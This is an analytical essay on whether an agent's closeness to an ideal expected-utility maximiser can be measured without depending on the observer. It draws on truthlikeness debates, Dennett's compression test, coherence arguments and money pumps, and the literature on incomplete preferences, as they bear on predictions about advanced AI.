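The causes of the robots' behaviour could support either description. Suppose P and Q both have maps that wrongly mark the best route as closed. Q follows its map every day. P has two further faults, which happen to send it down the best route on Tuesday and Wednesday. An engineer would count three faults in P and one in Q, as in the second description. But if each wrong trip had its own cause, the engineer would count one fault in P and three in Q, as in the first.

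Which of these causal stories is true doesn't depend on anyone's interests, so the realist has a point. But counting faults requires a rule for what counts as one fault. The count also measures how close the robots' internal workings are to a maximiser's, and a customer who cares only about parcels could still reasonably say that P is closer.

Pavel Tichý, who also worked on truthlikeness, replied to Miller more radically by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On this view, a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are next to it. Theory 1 is one step from the truth in the usual vocabulary and three steps away in Miller's, so the two sentences that supposedly express Theory 1 can't mean the same thing.

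This avoids the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence in the same weather, each in its own vocabulary, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. To say that one group is doing better, we would have to say that its vocabulary is better, which brings us back to natural properties.

Some philosophers instead measure closeness by where things sit in a classification, such as the biological one, which puts dolphins nearer to whales than to tuna. But Chakravartty explains in *Truth and Representation in Science* that this approach seems to require a single correct classification of the world, and that it is controversial whether there is one.

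### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is, rather than one people construct to serve their interests. If agency were a natural kind and expected-utility maximisers were its purest form, an agent's closeness to one might not depend on the observer. AI safety researchers debated online in 2026 whether agency is a natural kind.

The sceptic in this debate argued that agency is a useful way to summarise many other facts about how a system makes decisions. Human behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and language models are about as messy. The sceptic compared agency to personal identity as Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, such as psychological connections over time. The sceptic warned that if we forget that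 agency is a summary, we may assume that true agents maximise utility and that every agent we meet is a defective example.

One commenter replied, in the spirit of the philosopher W. V. Quine, that a category is natural enough if it is useful in our scientific framework. Agency seems to meet that standard as well as many biological concepts do, so the sceptic needs to say what stricter standard it fails and why that standard matters. The sceptic answered that a natural kind should have a clear boundary, or a clear property that things have to different degrees, but conceded that what we take to be clear depends at least partly on our interests.

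Boyd's work suggests that a natural kind need not have a clear boundary. His main example is a biological species, whose members share a cluster of features that mechanisms such as interbreeding help keep together. When one species evolves from another, some populations are in between, and drawing a sharp line through them would hide something important about evolution. Agency could likewise be a natural kind with vague boundaries.

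Another commenter argued that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that can sense, move and manipulate things, but agreed that the utility maximiser is a drastic over-idealisation. A utility function that captured an animal's behaviour would be at least roughly as complex as its genome, and would still fail where the animal has no clear preference between options. The sceptic added that evolution often settles for good-enough solutions.

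The evolutionary reply offers some defence of agency, but little support for the idea that closeness is independent of the observer. Dogs are a species, and biologists can recognise a dog without measuring its distance from a perfect dog. Agency might likewise be a natural kind with no special connection to maximising expected utility.

### Patterns that compress the data

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test for whether a pattern is real that doesn't require sharp boundaries. Dennett discusses pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which form wide vertical stripes with some random noise added. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions usually takes fewer bits, but the list gets longer as the noise increases, until describing the stripes saves nothing. Dennett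 holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

We can apply this test to agents A and B from the earlier example, where A made 100 small errors in 1,000 decisions and B made one very large error. Suppose every decision is between two options, so a full record of either agent's choices takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the options and the utility function can reconstruct the record from a list of the agent's errors, which takes about 464 bits for A and about 10 for B. If we can describe the utility function in fewer than 500 bits, both agents show a real pattern of maximising.

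The test also limits which utility functions a modeller can use, because a maximiser model has to be simpler than the behaviour it describes. A function that scores whatever A did as best has to encode A's choices, so describing it typically takes about as many bits as the record itself. Dennett makes a similar point about giving each possible picture its own name, since there are so many pictures that some of the names would need 900 bits.

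One drawback of the test is that it ignores how large a loss each error causes. B's description is much shorter than A's because B made fewer errors, and it would be just as short whether B's single error lost 1 unit or a million.

Dennett denies that the data always select one best pattern. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some of what Jones treats as noise, and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction. Dennett thinks the choice between such patterns can depend on how dangerous errors are and how much effort we can put in. One of his examples of a convenient oversimplification is the assumption that everyone in a market is perfectly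 rational and has perfect information.

Jones and Brown might also interpret the same person's beliefs and desires differently, and so make different predictions about her. If each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find a way to improve, Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling either account closer to the truth, and he says the choice of pattern would then be up to the observer. The philosopher James McAllister sees a related problem in science, where data contain many patterns and researchers need a way to tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon.

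Someone might try to settle such disputes by adding the lengths of the pattern's description and the list of exceptions, then choosing the smallest total. This is a sensible rule for someone who wants an exact record, but the total depends on the description language. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This difference hardly matters for a very long record, but it can easily reverse a comparison between two robots that have made three trips each. Miller's problem therefore becomes less serious as the data accumulate but doesn't disappear.

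Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test, on which a physical system has the pattern in a strong sense if a short program can compute the interpretation of the system as having it. For a trained network, we could ask how long a program we need to translate the network's states into beliefs and utilities. If the program has to be nearly as complicated as the network, the maximiser is probably more a product of the interpretation than a feature of the network.

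### The agent's own utilities

If P and Q have a utility function, it provides a comparison that Miller's trick can't reverse. Suppose each wrong route lowers the robot's utility by 2 units. P loses 2 units over the three days and Q loses 6. Q loses 4 units more than P whether we describe the trips as errors or as mismatches with Monday.

The agent's utility function may also determine how to combine losses. If it assigns a utility to everything that happens in a week, it already settles whether one disaster is worse than many small mistakes, so an observer has nothing left to choose. This makes the agent's own utilities perhaps the best candidate for an intrinsic measure. But as we saw with A and B, an agent that loses less utility may not resemble a maximiser more closely.

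The main difficulty with this reply is that it assumes the agent has a utility function. If the agent's preferences violate any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a modeller has to find the function that fits the agent best, which requires a measure of closeness. The modeller therefore needs such a measure before the agent's utilities can provide one.

Several utility functions might also fit equally well. Suppose a robot makes 100 trips. A function that assigns early delivery a value of 10 fits all but five of its choices, and a function that assigns it a value of 7 fits all but a different five. The choice of function therefore changes which trips count as mistakes, and so how much the robot lost. Dennett describes a similar case in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors.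 He says there is no answer to which program it is really running.

An agent could still have a definite utility function if some internal component stores its utilities and guides its choices. Researchers would have to study the agent's internal structure to find that component. Alternatively, every function that fits the agent reasonably well might give nearly the same losses, in which case the choice among them would make little difference, even if none were uniquely correct.

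### What every reasonable measure agrees on

Perhaps we can do without a single correct measure of closeness. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen compared theories by two of the possibilities each allows, the one closest to the truth and the one furthest from it. He counted one theory as closer to the truth than another only if it did at least as well on both comparisons and better on at least one. Some pairs of theories therefore have no ranking, because each theory does better on one comparison.

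We can similarly compare agents that have the same utility function and face the same number of decisions. We list each agent's losses from largest to smallest. If each loss on the first agent's list is no bigger than the loss at the same position on the second's, the first agent is at least as close to a maximiser by every measure that depends only on the sizes of the losses and never improves when a loss grows. For example, an agent that loses 1 unit on 50 decisions is at least as close as A by every such measure, and strictly closer by total loss.

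This ranking is objective in the sense that choosing a different measure of this kind can't reverse it, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For instance, A is closer than B by both total and largest loss, but B is closer by the number of errors. We can't rank them by counting the measures that favour each agent, because it is easy to invent more measures that favour either one.

We also can't count every conceivable measure of closeness. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is closer to the truth if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false consequences without having fewer true ones. In 1974 Miller and Tichý independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Adding a new truth to a theory that already contains a falsehood always adds a new false consequence too, namely that both claims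 are true.

The same thing happens with agents. If Q corrects its Monday route, it has one more correct trip, but Monday no longer matches Tuesday or Wednesday. If we count matches as well as correct trips, Q has improved in one respect and got worse in two. A ranking that required every measure we could define to agree would never place one imperfect agent above another. The ranking by lists of losses avoids this because it excludes measures that reward matching for its own sake. But excluding them relies on the agent's utilities, so this reply works only if the agent has a utility function or we have chosen one for it.

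### Convergence in the limit

Many claims about AI concern a trend in which systems come closer to the ideal as they become more capable. Measures that rank two systems differently may still show the same trend across a whole series of systems.

Suppose an agent makes n decisions and its loss on each is zero or more. Its total loss includes its largest loss, so the largest can't exceed the total. None of the n losses is bigger than the largest, so the total can't exceed n times the largest:

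largest loss ≤ total loss ≤ n × largest loss

If an agent's total loss shrinks to zero, its largest loss on any one decision must shrink to zero too. For a fixed number of decisions, the reverse is also true, so someone who cares about worst cases and someone who cares about totals must agree on whether the agent's loss is vanishing.

An agent's total loss can approach zero while its number of errors stays the same. Suppose it keeps making 100 errors, but the loss from each falls from 1 unit to 0.1 and then to 0.01. Its total loss falls from 100 units to 10 and then to 1.

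Even total loss and largest loss can rank agents differently before the limit. Suppose agent C makes a single error that loses 50 units. C is closer to the ideal than A by total loss (50 against 100), but A is closer by largest loss (1 against 50). The choice of measure still matters even if both agents belong to series whose losses eventually vanish, because any system that people use is short of the limit.

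The bound also weakens as the number of decisions grows. If no loss is larger than 0.001, the total over 1,000 decisions is at most 1, but over a billion decisions it could be a million. This matters if more capable systems also make more decisions. Suppose three successive systems lose the same amount on every decision:

| System | Decisions | Loss on each decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
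| First | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Second | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Third | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

These systems are approaching the ideal as measured by largest loss but moving away from it as measured by total loss. We can say that the trend is the same by both measures only if we hold the number of decisions fixed, or at least make sure that it grows more slowly than the largest loss shrinks.

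Barrett discusses in detail a real example of convergence from physics. Physicists can rewrite Newton's theory of gravity so that it describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, as Einstein's general relativity does. As relativistic effects become negligible, Einstein's theory converges to this version of Newton's. So Newton's theory is, in a precise sense, approximately true if Einstein's is correct.

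But the original theories still disagree about what is happening. Newton's theory explains an object's orbit by a gravitational force that pulls on it. According to general relativity, no force acts on the orbiting object, but someone standing still on the ground does feel one. Barrett concludes that, in at least one sense, Newton's description isn't even approximately true from the standpoint of general relativity. Similarly, a trained system's losses could shrink to zero while it still chose by habits that look nothing like an expected-utility calculation.

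## What coherence arguments show about near-maximisers

We could use an agent's own utilities to measure how far it falls short of maximising expected utility, but only if it has a utility function. Coherence arguments seem to avoid this problem. They are meant to show that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will sometimes throw away things it wants. If so, we might measure an agent's distance from a maximiser by how much it wastes, without an observer having to choose the measure.

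### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. These preferences violate transitivity, and no utility function fits them, since onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion.

Suppose she will pay one cent to swap her slice for one she prefers. She starts with a mushroom slice and a dollar, and a trader offers her three swaps.

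| Swap | Slice she holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $1.00 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | $0.98 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $0.97 |

She has the slice she started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds she has a mushroom slice and one cent. Philosophers call this a money pump. Her strategy is dominated, because she would have kept the same slice and all her money by refusing every swap.

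In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she had never traded. As long as she prefers more apples to fewer, we can see that she wasted something without knowing how much she values oranges.

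This looks like a failure by Alice's own standards, but it is hard to use it to measure how far she is from maximising expected utility. Suppose Ben makes similar mistakes and ends up one orange short. Alice wasted more than Ben if an orange is worth 2 apples, but less if it is worth 4. We can't work out the right exchange rate from Alice's trades, because she traded at several different ones.

Steve Omohundro brought the general argument into AI safety in 2007 and 2008. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes his claim that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Yudkowsky similarly describes a large family of theorems, each linking the absence of some self-defeating behaviour to a kind of consistency. He thinks that together they show why an agent that avoids dominated strategies must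 weigh utilities by something like probabilities. On this argument, if highly capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, we can describe them as expected-utility maximisers.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which the coherence argument works. Robert runs a hospital and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred. Buying only the transplant saves 102 fewer lives than buying the other two, and costs $890,000 more. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, setting aside complications about options too large for his remaining budget.

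But Robert need not have any price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Yudkowsky says that the argument concerns only how we can view Robert's outward behaviour. We could measure Robert's waste in lives only because the example specifies what he wants. If he valued a child's life as much as those of five elderly people, as Yudkowsky later supposes, the number of lives lost would no longer measure how badly he had done.

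### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence arguments don't rule out any behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates his objection with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. We can give it a utility function over whole histories of the world that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Under this function the creature is a perfect expected-utility maximiser, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

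Money pumps can be explained in the same way. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent could want a banana at one time, a carrot at the next, and an apple after that. Bales adds that any behaviour can also be explained through the agent's probabilities. The pizza buyer might care only about money and believe that her hundredth swap will win a prize.

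Some explanations of this kind are ordinary. Grace imagines an airline that boasts of money-pumping a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The traveller isn't worried, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

Shah's objection therefore applies to the proposed measure of closeness as well as to the prediction about AI. The pizza buyer wasted 99 cents if her preferences are about toppings, but nothing if they are about sequences of swaps. We can't say how close she is to being a maximiser until we know what her preferences are about.

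Dennett's compression test excludes a utility function that merely lists what the agent did, but a preference for short descriptions doesn't solve every version of the problem.

### The same choices from opposite goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that assigns zero to every outcome. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered agents that may not choose well. An observer of such an agent has to infer both a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into choices.

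A rational planner with reward function R picks the action for which R is highest. An anti-rational planner picks the action with the lowest reward. If its reward function is minus R, it picks the action for which minus R is lowest, which is also the action for which R is highest. The two planners therefore always do the same thing, although they have opposite goals.

The delivery robot, for which the long route was worth 6 and the short route 4, shows how this affects a measure of closeness. Suppose it makes 1,000 trips and takes the long route on 950 of them. The other 50 trips are mistakes that lose 2 units each, for a total of 100. If its real utilities are −6 for the long route and −4 for the short one, the short route is better, and the same trips include 950 mistakes with a total loss of 1,900, close to the worst possible loss of 2,000.

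Compression doesn't help much here, because negating both the reward and the planner adds hardly anything to the description's length.

If we choose R because it makes the robot's losses small, the small losses are no longer evidence that the robot is nearly a maximiser. It is still sensible to assume R because agents usually do what they want, especially if their developers trained them until they did well. But to show that the robot is nearly a maximiser, we would need other evidence about what it wants, perhaps from its internal workings or its training.

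### Restrictions on utility functions

Coherence arguments are empty unless their defenders restrict which utility functions an agent may have. Bales thinks the restriction must also accurately describe future AI systems. He suggests that we might find one by studying how current systems work, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. Either way, defenders need to know a lot about AI, although the arguments were appealing partly because they seemed to require very little such knowledge.

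A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong lists six possible meanings of the claim that smarter AI systems are closer to perfect utility maximisers.

| What "more like a maximiser" might mean | Problem raised in the post |
|---|---|
| Better at making the world the way the agent wants it | We need to define "wants" without circularity |
| The implied utility function is simpler | Maximising the value of your coins is no more rational than maximising their size, whichever goal is simpler |
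| The agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to a greater degree | There are only four axioms, which leaves little room for degrees |
| The agent loses fewer resources through violating the axioms | We can redescribe any loss as spending on something the agent wants |
| The agent's preferences stay consistent over time | Two chess programs of very different strength could count as equally good maximisers, if each just prefers whatever moves it makes |
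| The agent's preferences survive small, arbitrary-seeming changes | None, but the post favours combining this with consistency over time |

Each answer needs something to impose the restriction. The agent itself could do so in the case of wants and lost resources, if it has wants that exist apart from its behaviour. Simplicity, as we saw with compression, depends on the description language. Counting axioms depends on how mathematicians divide them up, since different sets of axioms can be equivalent. (There are finer measures of incoherence, but they also require choices about what to count.)

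Consistency over time is more promising because the environment might impose it. The post argues that an agent whose preferences keep changing will waste energy or money and lose out to agents with stable preferences. A commenter objects that people's preferences change all the time without harm. He sometimes wants to eat and sometimes doesn't, and he doesn't think restaurants are money-pumping him. The natural response is that he has a constant preference for eating when hungry. But then someone has to decide which changes in preference are acceptable and which are incoherent, which the restriction was supposed to settle.

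The requirement that preferences survive small changes has a similar problem, because changes that seem arbitrary to us might matter to the agent. A collector, for example, may reasonably care about a tiny printing error on a stamp. Still, noise in an agent's perception and computation is real whether or not anyone studies it, and an agent that reacts to all of it will probably struggle to get what it wants.

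Another commenter accepts that maximisers exist only in our models. On this view, an entity is irrational under a model to the extent that we have to add special exceptions to the model to describe it. For example, some Go programs play far better than any human but mishandle certain cyclic patterns, so if we model them as simply trying to win, we have to add an exception for those patterns. He points out that a person might look like a utility maximiser to someone much less intelligent and very unlike one to a superintelligence. He also suggests that one agent is more rational than another in general if it is more rational under a wide variety of simple, accurate models. That would make some comparisons independent of any particular observer, but it wouldn't rank two agents if the models disagree about which is more rational.

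### Caring only about how things end

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result for a restricted setting in which an agent moves through a series of states. The agent's current state and action determine its next state, so there is no uncertainty. Its utility depends only on its final state.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive from any of three depots to any other within an hour, and only its location at 6 p.m. matters. Its policy is to stay wherever it is. If the robot is a maximiser and stays at the north depot when it could reach south or east, north must be worth at least as much to it as either of them. The same reasoning applies when it starts at south or east, so the robot is a maximiser only if it values all three depots equally.

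The theorem generalises this example. A policy is inconsistent about two final states if it sometimes ends in one when it could have reached the other, and sometimes does the reverse. Such a policy can be optimal only if the two states have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is optimal only under complete indifference if and only if chains of such inconsistencies connect all the final states.

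This answers Shah's objection within the toy setting. If utility could also depend on earlier states and actions, the robot might prefer to stay put. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and hold that coherence concerns whether a system maximises utility over some specific things. They expect the lesson to generalise beyond the toy setting, and argue that if an incoherent system still fits a utility function, that function must mostly concern the short term. They also report that Shah knew his point was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different one.

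The theorem extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. Suppose a policy always ends within some margin of the best value it could have reached. If it ends at north when it could have reached south, then south is worth at most the margin more than north. If it also ends at south when it could have reached north, then north is worth at most the margin more than south. So the two values can't differ by more than the margin.

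To turn this into a measure of distance, we fix the scale by giving the best final state a value of 1 and the worst 0. A policy's distance from a maximiser is the smallest margin for which some utility function fits the policy. The robot that always stays put has a distance of 1, the largest possible, because it stays at the worst depot even when it could reach the best.

This measure is attractive because it doesn't require us to know the robot's utilities in advance, but it ignores many inconsistencies. Suppose there are 100 depots and the robot is inconsistent about three of them. We can give those three the same value, so its distance is 0 if its other choices are consistent. The measure can't distinguish an agent that is inconsistent about three outcomes from one that is indifferent between them.

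Even if we restrict utility functions to final states, we have to know that the buyer wants to keep her money before we can call the swaps in the pizza example wasteful. Such a function could give a higher value to ending the day with less money.

If an AI system cared almost entirely about distant outcomes, the restriction would come from the system and not from an observer. Wentworth and Lorell don't show that advanced systems will have such preferences, and a commenter on the theorem asks why we should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function from the restricted set. The setting also involves no uncertainty, which Wentworth and Lorell call its most important simplification, so the theorem doesn't cover how an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

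### Whether a theorem links incoherence to waste

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved the general claim about dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar results by Leonard Savage and others concern agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, and dominated strategies don't appear in them. Dutch book arguments show that an agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, but these arguments place no constraints on its preferences.

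Abraham Wald's complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. However, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such an agent has incomplete preferences, so it is not an expected-utility maximiser.

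Ruth Chang proposed a money pump for such agents, which Johan Gustafsson later discussed. The agent can first take the egg with a dollar or move on. If it moves on, it can take either the album or the egg alone. It might move on because it doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It would then be a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first offer.

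But the agent's preferences never force it to do this. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After turning down the egg with a dollar, the agent can't take the egg alone, so it takes the album.

Thornley argues that the rule could never make the agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what choices it will face, and it can predict what it will do later. The rule would cause trouble in our example only if the agent liked the album less than the egg alone. It would then also like the album less than the egg with a dollar, so both later options would be worse than the one it started with. The agent would have foreseen this and kept what it had.

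Gustafsson also has a version of the pump that is meant to force the agent to make the losing trades. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, not on past offers. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI must instead assume that advanced systems will in fact ignore past offers. He thinks this is doubtful, since taking past offers into account protects them from every money pump for completeness. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they can't replace the pump for completeness.

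If Thornley is right, we can't measure how close an agent is to a maximiser by how much it wastes, even when we know what it wants. Suppose one agent has a single preferential gap, between two trivial outcomes, and another has a gap in half of the pairs of outcomes it could face. If both follow the rule, neither wastes anything, but the agent with one gap seems much more like a maximiser.

Several commenters found Thornley's title misleading, because the theorems he lists are real and do concern kinds of coherence. Thornley replied that people may use the term however they like, but that the claim about dominated strategies remains unproved.

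One critic objected that defenders of coherence arguments never claimed that advanced AI would fit the ideal exactly. A powerful AI might violate the axioms only on one tiny matter that never comes up, and this would hardly affect the case for worrying about it. This seems correct, but the theorems show only what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, not how close it must come to satisfying them. Thornley is also making a different point, that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in every situation, not just those it is likely to meet.

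A more interesting reply is that an agent following the rule will gradually come to look like a maximiser. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, it can't accept anything it likes less than the album. As it makes more choices, the rule leaves it less freedom. Thornley agrees that after a wide enough variety of decisions the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but says this could take a very long time or never happen. Even if it happens, the utility function the agent ends up fitting may depend on the order in which other people presented its options.

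Another commenter argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so if an agent acts as if its preferences were complete, they are complete. Thornley responded with the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. We should expect the agent to change if its preferences are about flavours, because it is wasting money, but not if they are about sequences of trades. Anyone who uses a coherence argument to predict behaviour therefore has to say what the preferences are about, and once they do, we can observe incomplete preferences too. This is a good reply, and it shows that Thornley's objection is closely connected to Shah's.

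The original rule was too broad. Suppose you turn down a safe option for a gamble you prefer, and the gamble goes badly. If someone then offers you a slightly worse version of the safe option, it would be silly to refuse it just because you once turned down something better. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases in which the agent has resolved no uncertainty since turning the better option down. Another commenter noted that the agent has to use memory to keep track of what it turned down, and could perhaps put that memory to better use.

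### How much exploitation matters

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model how an AI will behave, but he points out that no one has produced a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. This may be odd, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

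Suppose we had a money pump for every axiom. Would advanced AI systems avoid them all? Bales points out that successful organisations don't. Consider a company board that decides by majority vote among three plans:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board therefore has a preference cycle like the pizza buyer's, even though each director's preferences are consistent. Companies face intense competition, but many still use majority voting, presumably because such cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other benefits.

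An agent open to a money pump loses nothing unless it goes through the whole sequence of trades. Bales thinks this will usually take someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right things to trade, though an agent could also face a bad sequence of choices by chance. An exploiter could also lie to the agent or threaten it, and consistent preferences wouldn't protect it from that.

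Consistency also has drawbacks. Effort spent on removing cycles could go into making the system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would is computationally intractable if the agent represents the world in enough detail. Removing a cycle can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI with a preference cycle prefers C to A and is designing its successor. If it removes the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, the successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI regards as worse than useless.

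Bales concludes that we should not expect AI systems to be fully immune to exploitation. He thinks exploitability probably pushes them towards approximating immune agents, particularly in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. The approximation may not be particularly close. On this view, a system can approximate a maximiser more closely in some situations than in others, depending on how much it benefits from being consistent.

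### Pressure from inside and outside

Grace answers Shah's objection differently. She agrees that an observer can always find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but denies that this makes the agent coherent. If the twitching creature has real preferences, and they don't favour that exact series of twitches, it has a reason to change.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes that were the reason for the upgrade. If the program actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these wants differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. That holds even though an observer could say it wanted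 exactly this sequence of purchases.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happily sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect only the quarrelling couple to drive off eventually.

If Grace is right, an agent's internal preferences could supply a standard that no observer chose. But this depends on the agent having such preferences, and Grace admits that it is unclear when something inside an agent counts as one. Grace also says that coherence arguments may not apply to an agent that merely tends to behave in certain ways. A language model might be such an agent.

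She calls the resulting pressure a coherence force. An agent might respond to it by reforming its own preferences, its designers might make it more coherent, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects the force's effects to be fairly predictable. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on something like twelve. It is unlikely to come to want an elaborate sequence of red and blue balls, even though that would be equally coherent.

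The force pushing agents towards coherence may be weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that the force changes an agent from within only if, roughly, the agent can detect its incoherence, faces a realistic loss large enough to make fixing it a priority, is motivated by that loss to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. It adds that, for all we know, the force acts "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox.

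Competition might eliminate wasteful agents even if they don't recognise their own waste. In a discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, one commenter argues that agents that care only about the distant future will, other things equal, outcompete agents that also care about something else. He says this is self-evident if "outcompete" means having more effect on the distant future. But that definition assumes the result, and a different kind of agent might win by other measures of success, such as number of copies or share of next year's profits.

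The post's author replies that agents which care only about the distant future might affect it more than other agents do without outcompeting them in the ordinary sense. For example, an agent that cares only about one branch of mathematics might make more progress by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general and need less supervision. It would then have a large effect on the future by filling it with agents unlike itself. The author also suggests that an economy might be a stable and increasingly powerful system without a fixed utility function. People who spend money preparing for an event have less influence if it doesn't happen. The economy's effective preferences in one outcome therefore depend on how likely people thought the other outcomes were, which violates independence.

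*Contra “Strong Coherence”* questions strong coherence partly on the evidence of evolution, the best-known case of strong selection. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake and in particular contexts. A commenter on the piece expects agents to resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about without ever becoming maximisers overall.

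Selection could still provide a standard of closeness that no observer chose, but the standard would depend on the environment. Suppose two trading robots compete in a market. One has a preference cycle and loses 3 cents each time someone offers it a round of swaps. The other has consistent preferences but spends 10 cents a day on the extra computation they require. At one round a day, the robot with the cycle is 7 cents a day better off. At a hundred rounds a day, it loses $3, and the consistent robot is $2.90 a day better off. The robots are the same in both markets, so a standard based on which robot wins can't be intrinsic in the stricter sense.

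Selection is also better evidence that agents are moving towards maximisation than of how close they are to it. If consistent robots take over the busy market, we learn that consistency was profitable there, but not how much more a perfect maximiser would have earned. We also shouldn't expect selection to remove all waste. Once the robots waste only 2 cents a day, a change that removes the rest but costs 3 cents a day would put them at a disadvantage.

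## Measuring how far beliefs and choices fall short of coherence

Coherence arguments show at most that an incoherent agent can end up losing something it wants. To judge how incoherent an agent is, we need a numerical measure. Philosophers have proposed such measures for beliefs, and economists for choices. Both matter here because an expected-utility maximiser needs probabilities as well as utilities.

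### Bets and distances

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so a person's credences in a claim and in its negation have to add up to 1. If Maya has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, her credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2.

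We can measure Maya's incoherence with bets. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. These bets are a Dutch book, which exploits incoherent beliefs as a money pump exploits incoherent preferences.

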